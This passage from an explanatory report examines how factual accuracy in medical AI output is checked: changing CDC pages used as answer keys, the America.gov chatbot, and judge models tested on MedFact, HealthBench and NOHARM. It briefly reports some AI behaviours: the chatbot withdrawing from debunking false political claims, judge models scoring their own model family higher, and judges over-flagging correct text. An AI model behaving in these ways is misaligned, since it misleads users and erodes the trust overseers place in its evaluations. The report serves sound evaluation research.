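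The CDC objects that these studies were only observational and could have missed an effect in a vulnerable minority. This is true, but the size of a study limits how large a missed effect could be. Suppose that 95% of 650,000 children receive a vaccine, and that 1% of both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated are diagnosed with autism. The margin of error in comparing the two groups would be about 12%. Such a study could not exclude a 2% increase in risk, but it would be very unlikely to miss a 50% increase.

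There is much less research on the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTaP). The CDC correctly reports that reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link with autism. A checker should record this gap. But there is also too little evidence to claim that DTaP causes autism, and the gap is no reason to withdraw a statement about MMR.

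The CDC accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, but its own page describes reviewers considering two such studies. In the 2012 review, they gave no weight to a study that had found an association between DTaP and autism, because it relied on a system that passively collects reports of possible side effects and had no unvaccinated group for comparison. In the 2014 review, they examined a study linking the hepatitis B vaccine to autism and judged the evidence insufficient.

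The CDC also highlights one result from a large Danish study of aluminum in vaccines. The study found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders overall, but its supplementary tables show a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminum among children born between 2007 and 2018. A single result like this is weak evidence when researchers have examined many outcomes and groups. In 40 independent comparisons with no real effect, about two will be statistically significant by chance.

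The CDC kept its "not evidence-based" verdict when it revised the page in July 2026. Funk reports that Senator Bill Cassidy then said he would support the nominee for CDC director. Politics had already affected the wording through the agreement about the heading. In August, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

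If a benchmark used the CDC page as its answer key, "vaccines do not cause autism" would have been marked right until November 19, 2025, when it would have become a wrong answer. A model would then have had to switch to the page's new wording to be marked right. Two laboratories could also get different scores for the same model if one had saved the page in October and the other in December.

If the designers of a test can overrule an official agency, they could pick whichever sources agree with them. They can reduce this risk by setting a rule for choosing sources before they see the verdicts. For example, they might rely on systematic reviews with documented methods for finding and grading studies, consult bodies in more than one country, and publish any disagreement. Under this rule, they would favor the earlier CDC statement on vaccines and autism for MMR and mark the evidence on DTaP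 as insufficient.

An official site remains the best source for what the agency itself recommends. For example, the CDC's current schedule can settle the policy claim "The CDC recommends the MMR vaccine." But "The MMR vaccine causes autism" is a claim about biology, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what an agency's website currently says.

### A chatbot that answers from official sources

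The same problem affects chatbots that draw on government pages. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched the chatbot America.gov, which bases its answers on official government sources. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped with its development. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and epidemiologist writing for CBS News, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. It got some right and some wrong.

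The chatbot may have given wrong answers because it misreported a government page or because it accurately repeated a page that was wrong. Better software could fix the first kind of error, but fixing the second requires a better source. A test should therefore score each answer twice, once against the page the chatbot cites and once against the best available evidence. A chatbot that accurately repeated the November 2025 page about autism, for example, could get full marks for faithfulness and still mislead a parent.

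Restricting a chatbot to official sources should keep out the clinics and supplement sellers that appear in a web search, and most government health information is uncontroversial. But the official sources may all share the same error. At an event on the day of the launch, Kennedy said AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor. Gounder points out that America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, so on disputed questions it is hardly independent of him.

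Her 37 questions are useful for finding particular errors but too few to estimate an overall error rate. If a chatbot answered 30 of 37 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 91%. Her questions also covered contentious subjects, where official sources are more likely to be unreliable than they are on a subject like treating burns.

The chatbot can also change quickly. America.gov at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, but it soon stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Its operators could change its health answers just as quickly, so any test result needs the date of testing.

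### What to record with every verdict

A verdict of "true" or "false" is of little use to a later reader who cannot see what it was based on. For each claim, the checker should record the source, the exact passage, the date of that version, the date of the check, the country or patient it applies to, and the strength of the evidence. The checker should also save a copy of the passage in case the page changes. The checker needs at least four verdicts: supported, contradicted, insufficient evidence, and not checkable with the available sources.

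| Claim | Verdict | Source and its date | Applies to | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | Contradicted | US government-commissioned review, 2014 | Children in general | High |
| The DTaP vaccine causes autism | Insufficient evidence | US government-commissioned review, 2021 | Children in general | Insufficient |
| A fasting glucose of 7.5 mmol/L on two tests means diabetes | Supported | American Diabetes Association threshold, 1997 onward | United States | Not applicable, because it is a definition |
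| Metformin is suitable for this patient | Not checkable | No kidney test in the record | One patient | Not applicable |

Scores should also be broken down by these categories. A model might do well on claims with strong evidence but invent an answer whenever the evidence is insufficient, and a single average would hide this. When the evidence is insufficient, the correct answer is that nobody knows, and a model that gives this answer should get full marks.

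These records also make a benchmark much quicker to maintain. Suppose 30 of its 1,000 verdicts rest on a page that an agency rewrites or a paper that a journal retracts, and each verdict takes five minutes to recheck. Someone can use the records to find those 30 and recheck them in two and a half hours. Finding them without the records could mean rechecking all 1,000, which would take about 83 hours.

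## Choosing who or what judges the text

Once the claims and sources are ready, a judge has to decide whether each source supports each claim. The judge can be a clinician or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Either can rely on a general impression or a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance.

### What each judge costs

Clinicians are too slow to check all the medical text that software writes. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) report in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. At five minutes a note, checking them all would take about 2,100 clinicians working full time.

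Judge models cost far less than clinicians. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, spent $60 on grading about 3,200 answers to questions from one medical benchmark, about 2 cents each. If clinicians were paid $120 an hour and needed five minutes per answer, the same job would cost $32,000. A rubric is expensive at first because physicians usually have to write it, but testers can reuse it for every later model.

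### How often clinicians agree with each other

Researchers usually test a judge model by comparing its verdicts with those of clinicians, but clinicians often disagree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers to clinical questions were correct. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers.

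Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who both call most answers wrong will often match. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The German physicians averaged 0.61, which implies they would have agreed on about 59% of the answers by chance.

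Agreement is lower on questions that call for more judgment. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's accuracy depended on which specialist's opinion counted as correct.

High agreement can also hide dangerous mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example in which a judge model and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes. In the other 10, the judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones.

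| Unsafe notes among the 100 | Agreement | Unsafe notes detected | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 45 of 50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 90% | 0 of 5 | −0.05 |

The judge in the bottom row is useless, although it agrees with clinicians 90% of the time. Readers of a report on a judge model therefore need to know how many answers were unsafe and how many of those the judge detected.

### How well judge models match clinicians

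On narrow questions, judge models can agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3. Physicians had split each expected answer into small criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a source. On 1,296 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion, the automated grader's κ with the majority of three physicians was 0.86. The physicians' average κ was 0.81 against a reference based on their colleagues. The two figures use different references, and all the answers in this comparison came from one model, so they do not show that the grader is better than a physician. Both did worst when judging whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

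Broader questions are harder for judge models. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judge models with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of pediatric advice in which judge models seemed to agree with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when the models had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

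Using several judge models helps less than we might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the pediatric test, the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and panels did no better than the best single judge. Results also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only those instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

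Judge models are particularly bad at detecting missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared a judge that read a whole clinical note with a procedure that checked the note fact by fact. A clinician reviewed ten notes on which the two methods disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-by-fact check every time. The whole-note judge had passed a note that omitted an antibiotic allergy. The test was small, with one clinician and ten notes chosen because the methods disagreed, but it suggests that a judge should have a list of facts to look for.

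### How MedFact tests a judge

MedFact, by He and colleagues, tests judges directly by giving them texts that may contain an error. The researchers started with 27,116 Chinese texts from a company's unpublished medical encyclopedia, question-and-answer pages and forums. Seven language models voted on which texts were too simple, too specialized or too garbled to use. Medical experts reviewed samples of these decisions over three rounds, and the researchers used their corrections to improve the filter. Three licensed medical professionals then labeled each of the remaining 6,405 texts correct or incorrect, marked any wrong words and wrote a correction.

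To make the test harder, the researchers dropped every text that all seven models had classified correctly. They also removed near-duplicates and had models paraphrase the rest. After a final review by medical professionals, 2,116 texts remained, half of them correct and half with a single error. One text, for example, lists "intermittent cardiac arrest" among the symptoms of varicose veins. About 89% of the errors are medical, and the others include invented citations and biased statements.

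MedFact leaves out the easy texts, so judges probably score lower on it than they would on ordinary medical writing. The selection also puts the seven models at a slight disadvantage, because it removed only texts that all seven had judged correctly.

He and colleagues tested 20 models on detecting whether a text contains an error and locating it. Half the texts contain an error, so flagging every text scores an F1 of 0.667 on detection. Most models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, and three medical professionals averaged 0.752. The published precision and recall can be converted into approximate counts, which are more informative.

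| Judge | F1 | Incorrect texts flagged, of 1,058 | Correct texts flagged, of 1,058 | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every text wrong | 0.667 | 1,058 | 1,058 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.666 | 1,027 | 1,000 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.520 | 401 | 84 | 65% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking mode | 0.714 | 807 | 395 | 69% |
| Medical professionals, average | 0.752 | 778 | 233 | 76% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged almost everything, so its verdicts were of little use. Qwen2.5-72B had a much lower F1 but was right more often, and its flags were a far more reliable sign of an error. An F1 of about 0.67 to 0.71 on this task is therefore weak evidence of a judge's skill.

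To locate an error, the judge has to identify the wrong words, so flagging everything does not help. GPT-4o decided whether each model had identified them, after its verdicts on a sample matched those of medical professionals with a κ of 0.87. The best model F1 without outside help was 0.686, from the medical model XiaoYi with step-by-step reasoning, and the human average was 0.701. XiaoYi reached 0.705 with retrieval from the collection that supplied the test texts. These differences are too small to show whether the model or the professionals did better.

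The human results also suggest that relying on one clinician is risky. On average, the professionals located only 66% of the errors, and 25% of their flags were wrong.

### Debate and false alarms

In MedFact, having several copies of a model debate a text mostly made the models more likely to flag it as wrong, even when it was correct. He and colleagues call this treatment of correct information as an error "over-criticism". The table shows how debate changed how many incorrect and correct texts two of the models flagged.

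| Judge | Precision | Recall | Incorrect texts flagged | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.549 | 0.910 | 963 | 792 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with debate | 0.531 | 0.957 | 1,012 | 894 |
| XiaoYi | 0.669 | 0.762 | 806 | 398 |
| XiaoYi with debate | 0.609 | 0.822 | 870 | 559 |

For XiaoYi, debate led to 64 more correct flags and 161 more false alarms. All five models tested this way shifted in the same direction. He and colleagues suggest that proposing a new error visibly adds to the debate, while agreeing that the text is fine does not. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

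False alarms are more of a problem in practice than in MedFact, because most real texts are probably correct. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 texts, 50 of which contain an error, and a clinician spends five minutes on each flagged text. At the rates in the table, XiaoYi would flag 38 of the incorrect texts and 357 of the correct ones, which would take 33 hours to review. With debate, it would flag 41 incorrect texts and 502 correct ones, which would take 45 hours, or 12 more hours to find three more errors.

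A false alarm can also lead a reviewer to remove good advice. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Clinicians should therefore judge a text themselves before they see a model's output.

### HealthBench and its rubrics

MedFact's judges receive a finished text with at most one error. A chatbot's answer can be good or bad in many ways, so HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives each question its own rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides separately whether the answer meets each one, and the score is:

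score = points earned / total of all positive points

The following invented rubric could apply to a question about what metformin does and how to start taking it.

| Criterion | Points | Answer with a dose of 5,000 mg | Answer with a dose of 500 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that metformin reduces the glucose the liver releases | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Says to take it with food | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions nausea or diarrhea | 3 | 3 | 3 |
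| Warns people with severe kidney disease | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Says to double the dose after missing one | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 10/18 = 0.56 | 10/18 = 0.56 |

Both answers lose points for leaving out the kidney warning, an omission that a claim-by-claim check would miss. But the answer with ten times the correct dose gets the same score as the safe one, because no criterion covers the dose.

HealthBench Professional, from 2026, covers questions that clinicians themselves ask. Its 525 tasks include working through a diagnosis, writing notes and finding evidence. The rubrics are much shorter, averaging about two criteria per task.

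Longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for more detail, its median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and its score rose. HealthBench Professional therefore has a length-adjusted score, which *InclusionMed* (2026) uses in its comparisons.

### Adding one error to an answer

In September 2026 Farrow and colleagues tested whether such rubrics detect medical errors. They had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, then had another model insert a single error into a copy of each answer. One answer could have several copies, each with a different error. The errors were of 13 types, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. A program checked that the rest of the answer had barely changed, and a third model checked that the error could affect a patient's care. GPT-4.1 then graded the original and altered answers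 in the resulting 1,921 pairs separately, using the same rubric for both.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. One altered answer recommended aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection. Both reviewers objected because aspirin can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children.

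The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most of their disagreements were about errors such as an invented study that supports a true statement, where the question was whether the patient would act differently. The reviewers saw the altered words highlighted, so this review shows that most of the errors mattered, but not that clinicians would have noticed them unaided.

Farrow and colleagues measured how well the rubrics separated the answers with the paired AUROC. (AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a general measure of how well scores separate two groups.) For matched pairs it is simple to calculate:

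paired AUROC = (pairs in which the original scores higher + half of the ties) / all pairs

Suppose a judge scores 100 pairs of answers. The original answer scores higher in 31 pairs, the two answers tie in 58, and the altered answer scores higher in 11. Counting each tie as half, the paired AUROC is (31 + 29) / 100 = 0.60. A perfect judge would get 1. A judge that scored at random would average 0.5, as would one that always gave both answers the same score.

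These are the rounded results for HealthBench. The researchers also tested HealthBench Professional and *LiveMedBench* (2026), which uses recent medical cases from the internet.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

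Ties were the most common result on all three. The split between wins, ties and losses matters as well as the AUROC, because a judge that preferred the original in 20 of 100 pairs and tied in the other 80 would also score 0.60 but would never prefer the altered answer. Some of the altered answers' wins are probably noise, since GPT-4.1 gave the same result for only 87% of pairs when it regraded them all.

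The inserted errors may differ from those that models make naturally, and nobody verified that the original answers were error-free. But the researchers got similar results with each of three models inserting the errors, so the low scores do not depend on which of the three was used.

### Why rubrics miss wrong doses

The rubrics detected some kinds of error much better than others. The table shows the share of altered answers whose rubric had no specific criterion about the changed content, for six of the 13 error types on HealthBench.

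| Type of error | Reviews saying it could change care | No relevant criterion | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that is not urgent enough | 100% | 24% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.774 |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 0.761 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 0.541 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.516 |

Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold said it could change the patient's care, but these errors were among those detected least often. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can predict that a good answer will mention emergency care, but will find it much harder to predict every drug, dose and threshold an answer might mention.

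HealthBench scores are averages over many conversations, so missing an error in one answer would matter little if models that made more errors still got lower averages. There is little sign that they would when the errors are wrong doses. The original answer scored higher than the version with the wrong dose in 20% of pairs and lower in 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model could therefore make many more dose errors than other models and hardly lose any points.

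A better judge model helps only partly. Farrow and colleagues regraded a similar set of 2,039 pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the paired AUROC was 0.656, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1. It rose from 0.555 to 0.630 for doses but stayed at about 0.54 for thresholds. Newer judges may know more medicine, but they still have to grade the answer against the criteria they are given, most of which do not concern the error.

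The researchers' test on MedHallu shows how a detailed rubric can make up for a judge's lack of knowledge. MedHallu takes its questions and correct answers from the summaries of medical papers, and a language model writes a plausible wrong answer to each question. Other models then try to detect the wrong answer, and their results determine whether the question counts as easy, medium or hard. With a general rubric that asked, for example, whether an answer was medically accurate, GPT-4.1 had a paired AUROC of 0.794, but the much smaller Qwen3-14B had only 0.583. With detailed rubrics that named the facts to look for, GPT-4.1 scored 0.826 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.785.

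On the hard questions, the small model with the general rubric scored 0.397, so it chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. But the detailed rubrics had an unusual advantage, because the model that wrote them had been given most of the summary each correct answer came from.

Farrow and colleagues found that 510 of the 1,000 correct MedHallu answers they examined referred to the study itself, with phrases such as "our findings", while the wrong answers rarely did. A judge could tell the answers apart by this difference in style, so the researchers left those questions out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *MedHal-Loc* that many of MedHallu's wrong answers reverse the whole conclusion instead of changing a few words. An expert accepted only one of 18 attempts by models to mark the wrong words. MedFact's task of locating an error may therefore not suit every chatbot error.

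### Checking claims by search

Farrow and colleagues first tried adding a criterion to the rubric for each type of error. GPT-4.1 flagged 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence, but only 30.8% of those with a wrong dose and 16.7% of those with a wrong threshold. It was also worse at recognizing invented evidence than the 90.6% suggests, because it often flagged real evidence too. When the researchers replaced invented studies with real ones, the judge still labeled the evidence fabricated in 29 of 30 answers citing studies from after 2024, and in 8 of 10 citing older ones.

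They then tried a simplified version of SAFE, which splits an answer into claims and checks each by web search. They used 380 pairs in which the rubric had missed the inserted error and given both answers the same score. SAFE identified the error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and flagged 87.5% of those claims as unsupported, so it detected about 295 of the 380 errors, or 78%. It did particularly well on wrong doses and invented evidence.

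But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, or about 210. If all those flags were mistakes, its precision would be 295 / (295 + 210) = 0.58 and its F1 0.67, no better than flagging every answer. Some of the flags may be right, because o3 could have made errors of its own. Clinicians would have to check a sample of the flagged claims to find out.

Better sources might reduce the false alarms, but using them costs more. Farrow and colleagues considered MedScore, which checks claims against medical literature. MedScore split each of their answers into 170 claims on average, compared with 36 for their own method, and the researchers could not afford to check them all.

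For doses, a simple program may be better than a rubric or a web search. It could extract each drug and dose and compare them with a table of safe ranges, which would catch a 5,000 mg starting dose of metformin whenever it read the text correctly. Some evidence supports combining judges with such rules. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted errors into the work of AI agents that use patient records. Judge models that saw only the agent's final answer wrongly flagged 56% of the correct cases. Judge models combined with a rule-based checker with access to the full record detected 97% of the inserted errors.

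### Which judge to use

A hospital that wants to publish a few hundred leaflets should have two clinicians check each one independently against the sources, and a third settle any disagreements. If each clinician finds 66% of the errors, as the professionals in MedFact did, two would find 88% between them if their misses were unrelated, but the real figure will be lower because some errors are hard for everyone. A judge model with web search can then look for errors that both missed. Its false alarms are manageable here because there are few texts and the clinicians have already formed an opinion.

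Someone comparing several chatbots needs to grade thousands of answers, and only a judge model can do that at a reasonable price. The judge should use rubrics that name specific facts, with a separate check of doses and thresholds. Clinicians should grade a sample of the same answers, and the report should include how many dangerous answers the judge missed. The judge should not come from the same developer as any of the chatbots, because judge models tend to give higher scores to models from their own family.

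A developer that also uses a judge's scores to improve a chatbot needs a separate test that the judge did not influence. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge model, but by 13.1 points according to a judge from another family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

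When a system is already in use, such as one that writes notes after each appointment, a judge model can read every note and send suspicious ones to a clinician. The judge needs the patient's record or a transcript of the appointment, because the note alone will not show what is missing. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the notes the judge passed. Suppose the judge passes 10,000 notes a week, and clinicians find serious errors in 6 of 300 chosen at random. The best estimate is that about 200 of the passed notes contain a serious error, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 430. At five minutes per note, reading the sample would take 25 hours a week.

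## Weighting errors by harm and counting what was left out

A judge that finds every error still has to turn them into a score, and most scores count all errors equally. Suppose two chatbots each make ten claims about metformin and get one wrong. One misspells the name of the company that sold the original brand, and the other gives ten times the correct starting dose. Both have an error rate of 10%, although only the wrong dose could put the reader in hospital.

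Over many answers, an unweighted error rate can even favor the more dangerous system, as in this invented comparison.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 500 | 300 |
| Error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Errors that could put someone in hospital | 5 | 30 |

Chatbot B has the lower error rate but makes six times as many dangerous errors. The error rate also doesn't count omissions. A better score needs a scale for the harm each error could do and a list of what a good answer should contain.

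### How NOHARM rates possible actions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that weights errors by harm and counts omissions. They revised it in mid-2026, with newer models and a new main score.

The researchers started from 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. They also made ten variants of each case by adding details, such as a past illness, that should not affect the advice. A model tends to do about equally well on all versions of a case, so the resulting 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated cases, going by the published correlations.

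Eight language models then suggested good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. After the researchers merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings. They considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost.

| Rating | Physicians' view of the action | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
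|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither | None |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe |

A rating's distance from 5 gives the severity of the error, and its direction shows whether the error is one of omission or commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. If two give an action a 9 and the third gives it an 8, leaving it out counts as a moderate error.

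To grade an answer, one judge model matches the answer's recommendations to the list and another reviews the matches. On 1,410 matches that physicians had also judged, the judge agreed with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another (average κ of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

### A severity-weighted F1 for one case

The main score is an F1 in which severe errors count for more. Mild, moderate and severe actions have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and uncertain ones have a weight of one-third.

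precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all listed actions recommended

recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a patient with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and no recent kidney test. The case and its ratings are invented.

| Possible action | Rating | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
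|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the kidneys before starting metformin | 9 | 24 | No | Yes |
| Start metformin at 500 mg a day | 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Advise a daily walk | 7 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Measure C-peptide, a sign of how much insulin the body makes | 5 | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| Order a CT scan of the abdomen | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |

Each answer recommends two of the three appropriate actions and one other action, so without weights both have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.67. With weights, the scores are far apart:

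Answer 1: precision = 9/10 = 0.90, recall = 9/33 = 0.27, F1 = 0.42

Answer 2: precision = 32/32.33 = 0.99, recall = 32/33 = 0.97, F1 = 0.98

Answer 1 scores badly because it leaves out the kidney test. Its needless CT scan hardly matters.

A tenfold dose could still receive only a small penalty, because Wu and colleagues give half credit for the right drug at a different dose. If Answer 2 recommended 5,000 mg of metformin, its recall would fall only from 0.97 to 0.85. If the list also contained "start metformin at 5,000 mg", with a rating of 1, the F1 would drop to 0.59. But the list, like the rubrics that Farrow and colleagues tested, contains only what somebody thought of beforehand.

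Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest at which small changes barely affected the ranking of models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it does not estimate how bad each kind of harm is, so there is no medical reason why one severe error should equal three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. A hospital could reasonably choose other weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, for example, the two answers would score 0.60 and 0.88, in the same order but with half the gap.

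### Results, and the comparison with doing nothing

Among the 20 language models and four clinical tools in the 2026 version, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases.

An answer that recommends nothing makes no false claims, but in NOHARM it does worse than every model. Compared with doing nothing, the best system reduced the share of cases with potential for severe harm by 92%, and the worst reduced it by a third. This comparison is artificial, though, because a doctor without AI would still examine the patient and order tests.

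The 37% also shows how much these rates depend on the scoring. In the benchmark's 2025 version, an answer that offered only reassurance had the potential for severe harm in about 29% of the 100 cases. Such an answer can't have got worse, so the increase must come mainly from changes to the benchmark. The rates are more useful for comparing systems tested in the same way than for measuring danger.

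The share of omissions should also be compared with chance. In 2025, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors, and *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) still gave that figure after the revision. But for a program that chose actions at random, the share would have been 63.9%, because of the mix of actions on the lists. Models do leave out critical actions more often than chance would predict, but much of the imbalance comes from how the test is built.

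The 2025 version also compares models' safety in medicine with their general benchmark scores. Across 31 models, an earlier safety score correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. Each benchmark therefore accounts for only about 40% of the variation in safety. Scores on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, had no significant correlation with safety, so even a medical test can fail to measure what makes advice safe. These results do not show whether a general test of factual accuracy would predict safety better, because GPQA-Diamond and LMArena measure general ability and popularity.

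### The dispute over clinical tools

In the 2026 version, clinical tools that retrieve medical literature did better as a group than the best general models. Lazarus reports that Doximity Ask, an assistant for doctors, came first. Daniel Nadler, the head of its competitor OpenEvidence, objected that the researchers had allowed a re-test and that the study had not been peer reviewed. Wu and colleagues say that one company asked for a repeat because it was updating its system during the first test. They publish both results, so readers can judge the effect of the re-test, but a second attempt is still an advantage the other products did not have.

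*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result, with general models beating the clinical tools it tested. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the version in *Nature Medicine* compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

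Both results could be right, because the studies tested different products on different tasks. Results also depend on the instructions. Wu and colleagues found that general models did their best only when the prompt asked for a complete plan, while clinical tools did not need such a prompt. A hospital should therefore test each product with the instructions its doctors will actually use.

### What physicians did with good advice

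In April 2026 Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study with 101 physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use internet search and medical references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. The researchers varied the order and graded the plans the same way as the models' answers.

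Access to AI significantly improved the plans, but many physicians made little use of it. They messaged the assistant in 222 of the 404 responses for which they could use AI, and when they did, they averaged only 1.8 messages. Sending more messages was not associated with a better score.

In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. The physicians also thought of good actions that the model had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's advice.

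That comparison somewhat favors the combined plan, since combining two lists can only raise recall. A physician may also have had good reasons for rejecting a suggestion. Still, a complete answer prevents harm only if the reader acts on the relevant part. The pattern here resembles what Bean and colleagues found among members of the public, who often failed to name a relevant condition after the chatbot had mentioned it.

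A second model can also review the first one's advice, though this did not always help in NOHARM. It worked best when a strong model did the final review and when the models came from different companies, probably because they missed different errors.

### Major and minor errors in clinical notes

NOHARM grades advice, but for software that writes up a consultation, an error is a mismatch between the note and what the doctor and patient said. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

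| | Hallucinated sentences | Omitted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major, per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The notes contained nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The published rates differ only about twofold because the two percentages have different denominators. A single hallucination is more likely to lead to harm than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues conclude, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors.

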